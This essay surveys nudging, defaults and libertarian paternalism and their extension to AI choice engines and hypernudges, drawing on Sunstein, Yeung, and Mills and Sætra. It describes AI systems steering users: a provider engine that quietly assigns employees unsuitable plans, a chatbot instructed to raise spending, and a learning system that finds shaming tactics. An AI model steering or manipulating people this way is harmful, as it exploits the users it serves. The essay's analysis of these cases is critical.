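# AI that steers people without force: nudging, choice architecture and managed dependence

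## What nudges and libertarian paternalism are

An AI system can direct what people do without forcing them. It can select the options a person sees, set what happens if the person does nothing, fit its advice to the person's habits, and become something the person relies on. Suppose such a system is capable and tends to favour what would be good for its users. It forbids nothing and threatens no one. Users can ignore it whenever they like, but most of what they buy, read, eat and save follows its suggestions. It is not obvious whether anything is wrong with this, or at what point help would become control. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued about a similar problem, steering by employers and governments, since the early 2000s, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from that debate.

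### Choice architecture, defaults and nudges

*Choice architecture* is the way options are presented to a chooser, including their order, wording, number and default. The *default* is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, gave the standard example in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003). The director of a company cafeteria finds that the order of the food affects what people take. If she puts the fruit before the desserts, customers may eat more apples and fewer Twinkies, though every dessert is still available at the same price.

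Putting the fruit first is a *nudge*, a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or significantly changing their costs. The definition goes back to Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 book. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) still uses much the same one, counting healthy food at eye level as a nudge but not a ban or a tax on unhealthy food. The definition doesn't mention motives, so it covers both a charity that shows pictures of starving children to help others and a shop that puts sweets beside the till for its own benefit.

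The best-known evidence on nudges is about defaults. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied the 401(k) plan, a workplace retirement account, at a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or telephone, choose a contribution rate and pick their funds. From then on, the company enrolled all new hires automatically unless they opted out, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund. The employer's matching contribution and the menu of funds stayed the same. The company also dropped its one-year wait for eligibility on the same day, which could have affected the result. But people who had joined in the previous twelve months became eligible that day too and still had to sign up themselves, so they make a natural comparison group. In the figures that Thaler and Sunstein take from this research,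 initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%.

The default also affected how much people saved. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) reports that fewer than 1% of earlier employees had chosen a 3% savings rate, but most of those who joined under the new system kept that default rate. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice from the company. The second cause is also relevant to defaults set by systems designed to give advice.

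Car insurance shows the same pattern. New Jersey's default policy was cheaper and limited the right to sue, but drivers could pay more for the full right. Pennsylvania's default policy included the full right, and drivers could give it up for a lower premium. About 20% of drivers in New Jersey ended up with the full right, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania, and Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that drivers in the two states wanted different things.

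A single nudge such as automatic enrolment, however, can transform a first decision yet have rather little effect on the outcome years later. Madrian and Shea, quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), warned that workers who stayed at the default through inertia might, after only a few years, have lower total 401(k) savings than under a plan that made them decide. *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, followed nine plans over the longer run and put the effect of automatic enrolment on saving at 0.6% of income. People change jobs, often before the employer's contributions are fully theirs, and many withdraw the money when they leave. The policy has spread nonetheless. NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* reports that 40% of private industry workers in the United States participate in plans with automatic enrolment, and a federal law of 2022 requires it of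 most new 401(k) plans. It is an open question whether the long-run effect would be as small with an adviser that stays with a person from job to job, since much of the loss in these plans occurs when people leave a job.

### Paternalism: hard and soft, means and ends

*Paternalism*, in the broad sense used here, is influencing or interfering with someone's choices for that person's own good. Philosophers usually define it more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* requires that the paternalist interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only out of a belief that doing so will benefit that person. Thaler and Sunstein do not require interference. They call a policy paternalistic if its makers select it with the goal of influencing people's choices so as to make those people better off. The encyclopedia entry objects that "benevolence" could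 then replace "paternalism" with no important loss. This seems right as a point about usage, but the broad sense suits this subject better because an AI that forbids nothing would often fall outside the narrower definition and still raise the same interesting questions.

Hard and soft paternalism differ in what it costs a person to go the other way. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, treats the difference as a continuum: a prison sentence for not wearing a seatbelt lies near the hard end, a small fine a long way down from it, and a vivid educational campaign near the soft end. (Philosophers also use "soft paternalism" for a different view, on which one may stop a man from stepping onto a broken bridge only in order to find out whether he knows that it is broken. That kind of soft paternalism can involve physical force. Sunstein's sense is the one in use below.)

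Paternalism can also be classified by whether it tries to correct people's means or their ends. Paternalism about means accepts a person's goals and tries to improve the route to them, which Sunstein compares to a GPS device. Paternalism about ends replaces those goals, as when an official steers people towards a long life although they have decided, for reasons they think good, to run certain risks. Libertarian paternalists generally claim to deal only in means. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, a recent restatement, Sunstein writes that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", a test whose difficulties are discussed later.

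Sunstein admits in the lectures that the line between means and ends is less firm than the GPS comparison implies. Suppose someone wants a cigarette now but will wish tomorrow that she had not smoked it. If her end is "to smoke this cigarette", almost any intervention overrides her ends, but if it is "for my life to go well", every intervention, however heavy, concerns only means. In such cases, Sunstein sets the question aside and asks about the person's welfare over time. That may be sensible policy, but he can then no longer claim only to be helping people get where they want to go. An AI that professed only to help its users reach their own goals would also have to choose how broadly to describe those goals, and a broad enough description would permit it to do nearly anything.

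### The argument for libertarian paternalism

*Libertarian paternalism* is the view that institutions may steer people towards better choices if people stay free to choose otherwise. The case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. People make predictable mistakes about their own good, even when the stakes are high.
2. In many situations some arrangement of the options is unavoidable, and the arrangement influences what people choose.
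3. An arrangement can improve people's choices while leaving them a cheap way out.
4. Therefore it is permissible to choose the arrangement that helps.

Thaler and Sunstein support the first premise with, among other evidence, a study in which employees saw the range of retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios. One was their own, and the others copied the average and the median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. In another example, patients are far more likely to agree to an operation when told that 90% of those who have it are alive after five years than when told that 10% are dead, and the wording affects doctors too. These results show that people err but, as Sunstein and Thaler acknowledge, not that anyone else would choose better for them.

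The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A cafeteria has to serve food in some order. An employer has to do something about the employee who never returns the form, and zero is not automatically the right contribution for that employee. It is hard to dispute that some arrangement is unavoidable, but this does not show that someone may choose the arrangement to bring about a particular result. A teacher must seat the class somehow, but that does not entitle her to use the seating to break up friendships she disapproves of.

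Thaler and Sunstein's original argument defines paternalism by its goal, but then concludes that "paternalism, in the form of effects on individual choices, is often unavoidable". They have shown only that the effects are unavoidable. A director who sets out the dishes in alphabetical order influences everybody's lunch without trying to improve anybody's welfare. Sunstein comes close to granting this in his 2013 lectures, where he allows that officials might, on his own definition, avoid paternalism even though they cannot avoid choice architecture. He adds that they can reduce their influence on choices but are unlikely to eliminate it.

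Thaler and Sunstein answer by comparing the alternatives. The director could arrange the food to make her customers best off, at random, or to make them as obese as possible. Nobody, they suggest, would recommend the second or third. In their longer article they add a fourth policy, giving people what they would choose on their own, but argue that within a certain range no such choice exists. If the order of the dishes decides what people take, they had no settled preference for her to copy. Making everyone choose explicitly doesn't solve the problem either. An employer can require each worker to tick "in" or "out", and enrolment then falls between the opt-in and opt-out figures. But somebody has still selected this arrangement, and it imposes a decision on people who would rather not make one.

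This is a good reply to the critic who wants planners to leave things alone. Once the director knows how the order of the food affects what people choose, arranging it alphabetically is a decision too, and she can hardly disclaim the results. But the argument is much weaker as a general justification for steering, because it covers only the decisions that a planner has to make. Thaler and Sunstein also discuss measures that a planner could leave out, such as moving the desserts to another part of the room, or Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which employees agree in advance to put part of each pay rise into their pension. At the first company to try it, those who joined went from saving 3.5% of pay to 11.6% in a little over two years. Such measures may well be justified, but the justification has to come from premises 1 and 3. The same holds for an AI. An assistant that lists three restaurants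 must put one of them first, but it does not have to send a reminder at six o'clock or learn which phrasing works best on this particular user.

Random placement also raises a harder puzzle. Suppose that chance produces exactly the counter that the well-meaning director would have designed, and the customers take the same lunch. Are their choices more autonomous than they would have been under her plan? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question and leaves it open. Any difference can hardly lie in the customers' thinking. It would have to lie in their relationship to the person who arranged the counter, and several later objections to benevolent steering are based on that relationship.

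Choice architecture can also arise without anyone designing it. Frey and Ethayarajh examined more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They found that after the release of ChatGPT, the listings carried markedly more information that helps predict whether an AI agent will select or pass over a product, with little or no change for human readers. The data are observational, and the change may come from deliberate design or from sellers copying one another. Either way, an AI that chooses on someone's behalf can itself be nudged, and may pass the effects on to a user who never sees the listing.

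Premise 3 depends on the right to opt out, which Sunstein and Thaler treat as their main protection against planners who are confused or badly motivated. But defaults are powerful because most people do not opt out. If inertia keeps a worker at a 3% savings rate that almost nobody used to choose, it would presumably also keep her in a somewhat worse plan. A low number of opt-outs is therefore poor evidence that people are content, though Thaler and Sunstein suggest using it as a guide. Still, people do leave when a default bothers them enough. Choi and colleagues report that when employers made automatic increases in the savings rate the default, only 40% of employees went along with the first increase, and more opted out later. The right to opt out seems to be reasonable protection against a default that hurts people immediately, but much weaker protection against one that is mildly wrong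 for a long time.

### Other kinds of influence, and soft AI control

Nudging is one of several ways to get workers into a pension plan. The state uses *coercion* when it makes contributions compulsory, as the United States does with Social Security. An employer that adds fifty cents to every dollar an employee saves offers an *incentive*. An adviser uses *rational persuasion* when they work through a client's likely income at seventy and the client joins because the reasons are good. A manager who falsely tells staff that nobody may leave the plan uses *deception*. An employer that enrols everyone but lets them leave with a telephone call is *nudging*, because it uses none of the other four methods.

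Nudging is not sharply separate from rational persuasion or manipulation. Sunstein counts warnings, reminders and labels as "educative" nudges, in contrast to "architectural" ones such as automatic enrolment, and a truthful warning is hard to tell from a short piece of rational persuasion. Some road authorities paint lane markings closer together before a bend so that drivers overestimate their speed and slow down. This nudge involves no lie, but it works through a false impression, so it is open to the complaint that it is manipulative.

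*Soft AI control* here means an AI's power to determine what people do by steering them and through their reliance on it, without using force or removing any option. No single nudge amounts to it. The cafeteria director arranges one counter, and her customers get their breakfast, news and pension from other people. The argument for libertarian paternalism applies to such arrangements one at a time, and it leaves open how to judge a system that makes most of them for the same person. Such a system might include what Sunstein calls a choice engine, a tool that uses facts about a person to recommend choices, and its users might be better off each time they follow it. The term implies no judgement about motives, so an AI could have soft control over people while meaning them only good.

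## The case for AI that steers people for their own good

Sunstein has argued that an AI could steer people well. He sketched the idea in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), developed it at length in *Brave new world?* (2025) and defended it on liberal grounds in *Liberal AI* (2026). He starts from the problem that ordinary nudges, such as a pension default or the layout of a cafeteria counter, treat everyone alike, although people differ in what they want and how they respond. An AI that knew something about each person could help those who need help and leave the others alone.

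### Average effects and welfare effects

Three findings about uniform measures support this starting point. One, on calorie labels, comes from Thunström (2019), *Welfare effects of nudges*, which asked 417 Americans to imagine eating out with a friend. They chose between two pasta dishes at the same price, knowing that one had 500 calories and the other 1,000, but not which was which. The survey then treated whichever dish a person preferred as the 1,000-calorie one, and some participants learned this before stating how much extra they would pay for it. The information lowered what people would pay, but least among those with poor self-control over eating, who also tended to report bad feelings about the information. On average, participants valued the calorie information at 39 cents, but 45% would have paid not to see it.

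Sunstein concludes that calorie labels could make people in some populations worse off. But Thunström's study is weak evidence of net harm, because its overall result is positive and based on imagined meals. It is better evidence that the label did least for the people who most needed it.

Home energy reports, which compare a household's energy use with its neighbours', also have mixed effects. In a field experiment described in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) found that the reports raised social welfare, but that the usual evaluations exaggerate the gain by ignoring costs to recipients. Some households would pay to stop the reports. Sunstein thinks sending them only to people who want them and would benefit could do significantly more good.

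The third finding, from *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), is the most troubling for uniform nudges. Health labels reduced purchases of sugary drinks, and fuel economy labels reduced purchases of cars with poor fuel economy, but the labels may have lowered welfare. In Sunstein's account of the drinks experiment, graphic warnings had a much smaller effect on people with self-control problems than on people without them, and the average participant would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing the warnings.

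A label can move average consumption in the right direction and still do harm, because welfare also depends on how mistakes vary from person to person. Suppose that Ann drinks four cans of soda a week more than she would want on reflection, that Bob drinks exactly what he wants, and that the harm from a mistake is the square of its size. Total harm is then 16 + 0 = 16. A label that makes Bob give up two cans and has no effect on Ann lowers average consumption by one can. But Bob now drinks two cans fewer than he wants, so total harm rises to 16 + 4 = 20. The average error has fallen from 2 to 1, but the variance of the errors has risen from 4 to 9. If Ann had given up the two cans instead, average consumption would have fallen just as much, and total harm would have dropped to 4.

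List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, show another way a nudge's effect on behaviour can mislead. They collected 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of cigarettes, alcohol, flu vaccination, electricity and water, and calculated what price change would have the same effect as each kind of nudge. The average electricity nudge cuts consumption by 4.75%, about as much as an 11% tax would, and the average vaccination nudge raises vaccination as much as making the flu shot free. Nudges change more behaviour per dollar than taxes or subsidies in all five markets. But in every market except cigarettes, taxes or subsidies at full scale add more to total welfare, because they can change behaviour much more. The main estimates assume that nudges correct mistakes, which the label studies suggest is false for many people, but the ranking of policies stays the same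 when List and colleagues relax that assumption.

### Internalities and choice engines

The simplest choice engines only supply missing information. Someone who asks for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours might receive a short list. Sunstein also hopes that engines could reduce *internalities*, the costs that people's choices impose on their own future selves. Many internalities come from *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. In one of his examples, a buyer with present bias turns down a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but would save $8,000 over ten years.

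In 2012 the US Department of Transportation estimated the benefits of new fuel economy standards at $633 billion over fifteen years, of which $529 billion was money that consumers would save. But researchers dispute whether car buyers undervalue future fuel costs. A study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, which Sunstein cites, looked at car purchases after misstated fuel economy figures were corrected. It found that buyers treat a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to between 16 and 39 cents of the car's price. Other research finds that buyers do respond to fuel prices, and that telling them more about fuel economy does not change what they buy. The second result is ambiguous, since the buyers may have known the facts already or may have ignored them. Someone may also prefer a fast car to a cheap one, in which case there is no internality to correct.

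The concept also assumes that a person today and the same person in ten years should be treated as one person with a single set of interests. Sunstein acknowledges that someone might regard their future selves as different people, but he sets that view aside.

If internalities are real but vary from person to person, uniform remedies work badly. Buyers can ignore a fuel economy label, while a legal standard constrains even those who have thought about fuel and still want a large car. A choice engine could collect each buyer's priorities, add up the running costs, and present the options as Good, Better and Best, or mark a single car as Best For You.

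Such an engine would make further decisions that the buyer might not notice. Sunstein imagines one version that gives very little information and another that gives a great deal. The AI might set the default between them by predicting what the person would choose if informed and unbiased. He also imagines rankings that include harm to others, for example by counting $100 for each ton of carbon emitted. A car could then rank as Best mainly because it is best for the climate. He suggests that an engine could show the ranking both with and without such costs. Buyers seem to need something like this to know whose good a recommendation serves.

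There is much less evidence that an AI could do all this than that uniform nudges misfire. In 2024, Sunstein asked ChatGPT which large dog to get for a suburban house and which mid-size cars have good fuel economy, and he liked the answers. He knows a lot about dogs, so he could tell that the first answer was good, but the people with most to gain from a choice engine often can't check its advice. The label studies show that nudges could be better targeted, but not that an AI can find the right people.

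### Degrees of paternalism

Engines also differ in how strongly they steer people, which Sunstein illustrates with retirement plans. A non-paternalistic engine gives the employee a menu of plans, given what is known about her. Other engines are mildly, moderately or highly paternalistic. He doesn't describe the mild kind separately, but automatic enrolment in a suitable plan with an easy exit would presumably qualify. A moderately paternalistic engine puts real obstacles in front of certain plans, such as those with high fees. The employee might have to read a warning, confirm her choice or click several times. A highly paternalistic engine forbids every plan except the one it rates best, or makes the others extremely hard to get.

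The high end of this scale is no longer libertarian paternalism, and an engine that removes options is not soft AI control either. The moderate engines are harder to classify. By definition, a nudge does not make an option significantly more difficult to choose, but enough extra clicks will.

Sunstein calls the obstacles in a moderate engine "light patterns", meaning designs that help consumers. "Dark patterns" harm them, for example by enrolling them automatically in costly programmes of little value. The same technique can be either, so nobody can classify a design without knowing which choice is better for the consumer. For example, an "are you sure?" screen is a light pattern when an employee is about to pick an overpriced fund, but a dark pattern when she is about to leave it.

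If information works worst on people with the least self-control, as the calorie study suggests, an engine can help them only with something stronger, such as defaults and obstacles. Good targeting would give mostly information to people who already manage well, and the heaviest steering to people who don't. Sunstein does not draw this awkward conclusion, but his argument seems to lead to it. Because people with poor self-control would be steered the most, they would have the most reason to care who designed the engine.

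### A worked example

An invented example shows what personalisation can add. A firm has 100 employees and two retirement plans. Plan A suits 60 of them and plan B suits the other 40. Whatever the default, a fifth of the people in the wrong plan notice and switch.

If the firm enrols everyone in plan A, 60 people start in the right plan. Of the 40 in the wrong one, 8 switch, so 68 end up in the right plan. If an AI instead sets each employee's default by predicting which plan suits them, and is right 90% of the time, 90 people start in the right plan and 2 of the other 10 switch, so 92 end up in the right plan. In general, if a default is right for a share *p* of people and a share *r* of those in the wrong plan switch, the share who end up in the right plan is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). The personalised default's advantage comes entirely from people who would not switch out of the wrong plan. As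 long as there are some, it does better whenever it is right for more than 60% of employees.

Even the better default leaves some people worse off. If the AI has the same error rate for both groups, the number of plan B people in the wrong plan falls from 32 to about 3, but about 5 plan A people, all of whom were in the right plan under the uniform default, end up in plan B.

A provider can also use the same predictions against employees. Suppose each plan includes a costly feature, say early withdrawals in plan A and a guaranteed income in plan B. The provider profits most from members who pay for a feature and never use it, so it enrols each employee in the plan that the AI predicts will *not* suit them. Only 10 people start in the right plan, and 18 switch to it. The remaining 72 stay in the wrong plan because they do not check, far more than under the uniform default.

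A more careful provider would also predict which 20 people are likely to switch and place them honestly. The AI places 2 of those 20 wrongly, and they switch, while the other 80 people never complain.

| Default | Right plan at first | Switch | Right plan in the end | Wrong plan in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A for everyone | 60 | 8 | 68 | 32 |
| Personalised to suit employees | 90 | 2 | 92 | 8 |
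| Personalised to suit the provider | 10 | 18 | 28 | 72 |
| The same, but honest with likely switchers | 26 | 2 | 28 | 72 |

The engine that is best for employees and the provider's more careful engine produce the same number of opt-outs, so an employer who judged the default by how many people leave it, as Thaler and Sunstein suggest, could not tell the two engines apart.

The numbers are made up, but the assumptions are plausible. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reports that nearly two-thirds of automatically enrolled workers in one study had changed nothing when researchers observed them three to fifteen months into the job. The Decision Lab's *How using age-based defaults can nudge 99% of employees* describes research on a choice between a pension with a promised income and one that depends on investments. A default based only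 on age directed over 99% of employees to the plan that the researchers calculated was best for them. That calculation depended on how much risk people will accept, which an employer cannot tell from their age. Employees who strongly dislike risk do better with the promised income at any age.

Jacob Russell argues that nudging and disclosure have done a poor job of improving how workers invest their retirement savings, because conflicts of interest are so common there. Sunstein lists ways a retirement engine could serve the provider or suit workers badly, including high fees, too little diversification and automatic enrolment in money market accounts with low returns. The best-known success of nudging, at the company Madrian and Shea studied, had the last of these faults, because the default was a money market fund.

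### What follows if the AI knows more

*Liberal AI* considers whether people would still have good reason to choose for themselves if an engine were both honest and accurate. It draws on John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended free choice with arguments about knowledge. Brendan McCord sets out the reasoning in *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay that criticises the paper. Mill held that each person has far better means of knowing their own circumstances than anyone else has, while outsiders who interfere rely on general presumptions that are probably wrong or misapplied. Hayek similarly argued that the knowledge that matters in an economy is scattered among people who know their own particular time and place, so a central planner cannot gather it.

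The argument then continues:

1. People should choose for themselves because they know their own situation best.
2. An AI with someone's medical records, spending and past mistakes could know parts of that situation better than the person does.
3. Where it does, this reason for leaving the choice to the person is weaker.

This is plausible, but it answers only part of Mill's case. Mill also says that each person is the one "most interested in his own well-being". A company's AI could know everything about an employee's finances without the company caring how she retires. Better predictions don't fix this problem and can make it worse, as the provider's engine shows.

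Sunstein defends freedom of choice partly on the ground that people care about different things, but this too is largely a point about knowledge. A regulator can't know what each of several million drivers wants. If an engine could, their different tastes would no longer be an obstacle to choosing for them. On the knowledge argument alone, every improvement in AI would strengthen the case for moving from menus to defaults and from defaults to mandates. Sunstein accepts some of this in *Brave new world?*, which treats freedom of choice as a presumption that large internalities can defeat. In *Liberal AI* he also connects it to autonomy and dignity, which do not obviously depend on who knows more. He has to rely mostly on these commitments to argue that even a very accurate engine should leave people a way out.

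Sunstein seems aware that Mill's case was not only about knowledge. McCord quotes him as writing that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic", and replies that choosing also develops the ability to choose. The strength of that objection depends on how reliance affects judgement. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism*, finds a similar tension in his views. He accepts Hayek's view of knowledge, but in his behavioural economics the state tries to identify what is good for citizens.

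Sunstein also argues from autonomy. In a seminar described in *Second-order agency*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, he distinguishes making a choice from deciding whether to make it. A person who finds pensions tedious may decide to let an AI handle hers. Insisting that she choose for herself would be paternalistic, because it would override that decision. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that delegating a choice always means losing control of it, but it applies only to people who have decided to delegate. The employee who never returned the form has made no such decision, and personalised defaults most affect people like her.

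### The risks he concedes and the safeguards he wants

Sunstein accepts that real engines may be too coarse or biased. An engine that relies on a few simple facts, such as age and income, will repeat many of the errors of uniform policies. He cites research in which large language models show some of the same biases as people, and warns that AI could have others that no human shares and nobody has anticipated. A biased engine could be worse than a biased adviser in one respect, because it may repeat the same mistake for everyone who uses it.

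He worries most about self-interested or malevolent designers, who could use an engine to find out what people don't know and what biases they have, and then exploit both. To illustrate, he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It recommended showing customers much more expensive cars first, quoting the monthly payment instead of the full price, and lending the car for a long test drive so that people come to feel they own it. The answer began and ended with remarks about ethics, but he points out that a seller could easily ignore them. In *Liberal AI* he adds that illiberal AI already exists.

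He therefore asks governments to update existing consumer protection law for AI. They might restrict hidden fees and clearly identifiable *dominated options*, which are worse than some alternative in at least one respect and better in none. He leaves open whether designers of choice engines should count as fiduciaries, with a legal duty to act in their users' interests, but says that all choice architecture deserves, at a minimum, scrutiny for deception and manipulation.

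The specific measures would catch crude abuses, such as a default fund that costs more than an identical one. They would not catch the provider in the worked example. Neither of its plans is dominated, since each is best for somebody, and it could publish every fee. The harm comes from how it assigns employees to plans. To detect that, a regulator would have to compare each person's default with the plan that suited them, and would need much of the same personal information as the engine.

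## How an AI steers without force

The retirement engines in the worked example steer people only through the default. Without removing any option, an assistant that someone consults all day can also choose which options the person sees, write the first draft of their letters, learn what has worked on them before, and build a preference into the wording of an answer.

### Four means of steering

An AI can steer people by selecting and ranking information because nobody has time to look at everything. *The autonomous choice architect* (Mills and Sætra, 2022) uses Facebook's news feed as an example. According to the 2015 figures it cites, the feed picked about 300 posts a day for each user from an average of around 1,500. Users could still visit any page and see what they had missed, so Mills and Sætra count the feed as a nudge. But a user would have to go through every page every day to find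 the other 1,200 posts, so the freedom to look elsewhere is worth less as the number of options grows.

*Defaults* are familiar from pension plans, and first drafts work in much the same way. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to answer a landlord who wants to raise the rent. The draft politely accepts the increase and asks for a new boiler. The tenant can change any of it, but the landlord will receive whatever she leaves alone, so each sentence is a small default. The draft has also decided what the letter is about. She may spend ten minutes improving the paragraph on the boiler without considering whether to refuse the increase. (Experiments on autocomplete, described later, test whether suggested text changes opinions too.)

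*Personalising from data* can mean two things. Mills and Sætra distinguish personalising what a choice architect steers people towards from personalising how it steers them. The retirement engine personalised what it steered people towards. A system could instead steer everyone towards the same plan, but use a default on one person and a message about colleagues' choices on another. Mills and Sætra describe shops that could learn when in the month a customer tends to splurge and adjust their prices and sales tactics to match. A shop could do this by learning what works on a customer, without knowing what is good for them. Sunstein's case for choice engines is mostly about finding the right option for each person, and it gives much less support to finding the words each person is least able to resist.

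In conversation, an AI can combine framing, omission and the order of options in a single answer. Zac and Gal, writing in ProMarket, describe an experiment in which 265 people had €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and kept whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer people to more expensive products within the budget. People with a chatbot spent more, and those with the altered version spent over a euro more on average. The products they bought had no better customer ratings. One chatbot reply to a shopper who wanted a black T-shirt suggested something that would last longer, with the words "why not invest just a bit more".

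Zac and Gal link the extra spending to what the chatbots showed and how they described it. Amazon's search favours best sellers, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more. The altered chatbot also used slightly warmer language. Trust does not explain the extra spending, since the chatbot users reported less trust than the people who searched, and found the task harder. Customer ratings are a rough measure of quality, so some of the more expensive clothes may have been better. People also spent more with the ordinary chatbots, which nobody in the experiment had told to raise spending, so the effect did not depend on bad intentions. A page of search results also gives shoppers some idea of the alternatives, while an answer that recommends three shirts does not show what else is available.

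### The hypernudge

Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, introduced the term *hypernudge* in 2017 for a nudge that a system personalises from data and keeps updating as the person responds. Imagine an assistant whose goal is to get a user called Maya to take a walk in the evenings. It repeats four steps:

1. **Predict.** From Maya's past behaviour and that of similar users, the assistant estimates how likely she is to go out after each message it could send.
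2. **Present.** It sends the message with the best estimate, or now and then a different one to find out how well that works.
3. **Observe.** Her phone records whether she goes for a walk.
4. **Update.** The assistant revises its estimates and starts again.

Suppose a plain reminder gets Maya out for a walk on 3 evenings in 20, and a message that her sister has already been for one gets her out on 9 in 20. The assistant will then mostly mention her sister, even if nobody understands why that works better. If Maya grows tired of hearing about her sister, the assistant's estimate of how well that message works falls, and it tries something else.

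A fixed nudge, like the cafeteria director's counter, is the same for everybody, while a hypernudge can give each of several million people a different arrangement and use data from one person to steer another. In Yeung's account, the operator uses the data to adjust each person's surroundings, keeps the information for use elsewhere, and finds trends across the population that change what each person sees next.

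The feedback loop is also much faster with AI. An employer might change its pension default once and wait years for the results, but a news feed can change every time someone opens it. As Mills and Sætra point out, no number of people could choose which posts to show a user in the time the app takes to load.

Hypernudges are also harder to see. Anyone in the cafeteria queue can notice that the fruit comes first, and customers who compare notes will find they saw the same counter. But Maya's message appears only on her phone, on a single evening. Her neighbour gets a different message, so comparing notes would tell them little about the pattern behind both.

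The loop also affects the protection that libertarian paternalists rely on most, the freedom to ignore a nudge. The fruit stays where it is when customers walk past it, but each message Maya ignores gives the assistant information that helps it find one she won't ignore, even though she is still free to stay at home every evening.

There is some evidence that people like hypernudges, which use AI and personal data, less than ordinary nudges. For *An Empirical Study for the Acceptance of Original Nudges and Hypernudges*, Yamazaki asked 596 people in Japan to judge 16 ordinary measures, such as calorie labels and automatic enrolment with green energy suppliers, and another 596 to judge hypernudge versions. The hypernudges were less acceptable overall. However, respondents tended to accept some of the least flexible hypernudges and reject those that used their children's data, so they may have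 objected more to the use of the data than to the steering.

### Steering that nobody designed

Mills and Sætra call an AI that steers people without force an *autonomous choice architect*. They argue that a choice architect, human or not, basically takes a set of possible designs and picks the one most likely to achieve some objective. Setting a default, for instance, means picking one option from a list. A machine can do this too, often with far more data than a person could use.

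They illustrate the change with a restaurant. At first the manager designs the menu by hand, perhaps putting a profitable dish where people will notice it. Then she sets up a screen that switches to a different menu at five o'clock, but she still designs both menus. Finally the company puts a menu on each customer's phone and lets a learning system arrange it, using data on that customer and a single instruction to maximise long-term profit. Nobody at the company chose the menu a particular customer sees, and nobody there can explain why the customer sees it.

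The system tries many arrangements, measures how each affects profit, and keeps those that do best, so it can arrive at this without a theory of human weakness. Some arrangements will do well because they help people find food they like. Others will do well because, say, people eating alone order more when the cheapest dishes come last. Both count as improvements because the system's objective doesn't distinguish between them.

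A kinder objective would not solve this problem. Suppose the restaurant's system has the goal of improving customers' health, and it finds that one man orders salad whenever the menu opens with a picture that makes him ashamed of his weight. It would keep using the picture. The man would eat better, by a method that the owner might have rejected at once if anyone had proposed it to her. So good intentions at the top do not guarantee that the steering is of a kind that well-meaning people would choose. (Training a chatbot on its users' approval raises a similar problem, discussed later.)

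In 2022, Mills and Sætra could still say that people invented the nudges and machines only selected among them. This limit is weaker for language models, which write new text in every answer. Nobody has listed or checked everything they could generate.

Mills and Sætra nevertheless hold people responsible for what these systems do. They argue that nudging has nearly always been indirect. When someone puts up a poster, for example, it is the poster that influences the customer. An AI adds another layer between that person and the customer, and complexity makes the people behind the system harder to see, but they still set its objective and put it to use. This is a convincing account of whom to blame, but it is less helpful for preventing harm, because an owner cannot reject a method in advance if she doesn't know that her system has found it.

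### How strong steering is

Researchers disagree about how much even ordinary nudges change behaviour. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average difference of 0.43 standard deviations (*d* = 0.43) between people who were nudged and people who were not. An effect of this size would put the average nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of the comparison group.

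Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied in the same year with *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that don't, so the average of published results is usually too high. Correcting for this bias reduced the average effect to 0.04, with a margin of error that extended to zero. An effect of that size would put the average nudged person ahead of about 52% of the comparison group. Maier and colleagues allowed that some nudges may still work, since the results varied widely.

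*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collects all the trials run by two American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people, and the average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to publication bias, made worse by small samples.

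The lower figure is probably the better estimate of what a typical nudge does in practice, but an average over very different nudges is a poor guide to any one of them. Automatic enrolment, for example, raised initial pension membership by 37 percentage points. Small effects can also add up when one system influences many decisions. If an assistant arranged 50 choices a day for someone and had a 1.4% chance of changing each one, it would change about 255 a year. This assumes that the effect doesn't fade with repetition. It may well fade, although a hypernudge would respond by trying something new.

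Few recent trials isolate the kind of steering an AI would do, but a study of feed ranking comes close. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Showing people more or less hostile political content shifted their feelings about the other party by just over two points on a 100-point scale. Nobody argued with the participants, so the effect came from selection and ranking. The effect was small, but the intervention was brief and changed only one kind of content. The shopping experiment by Zac and Gal also tests steering, but it combines selection with framing, and its results don't show how much each contributed.

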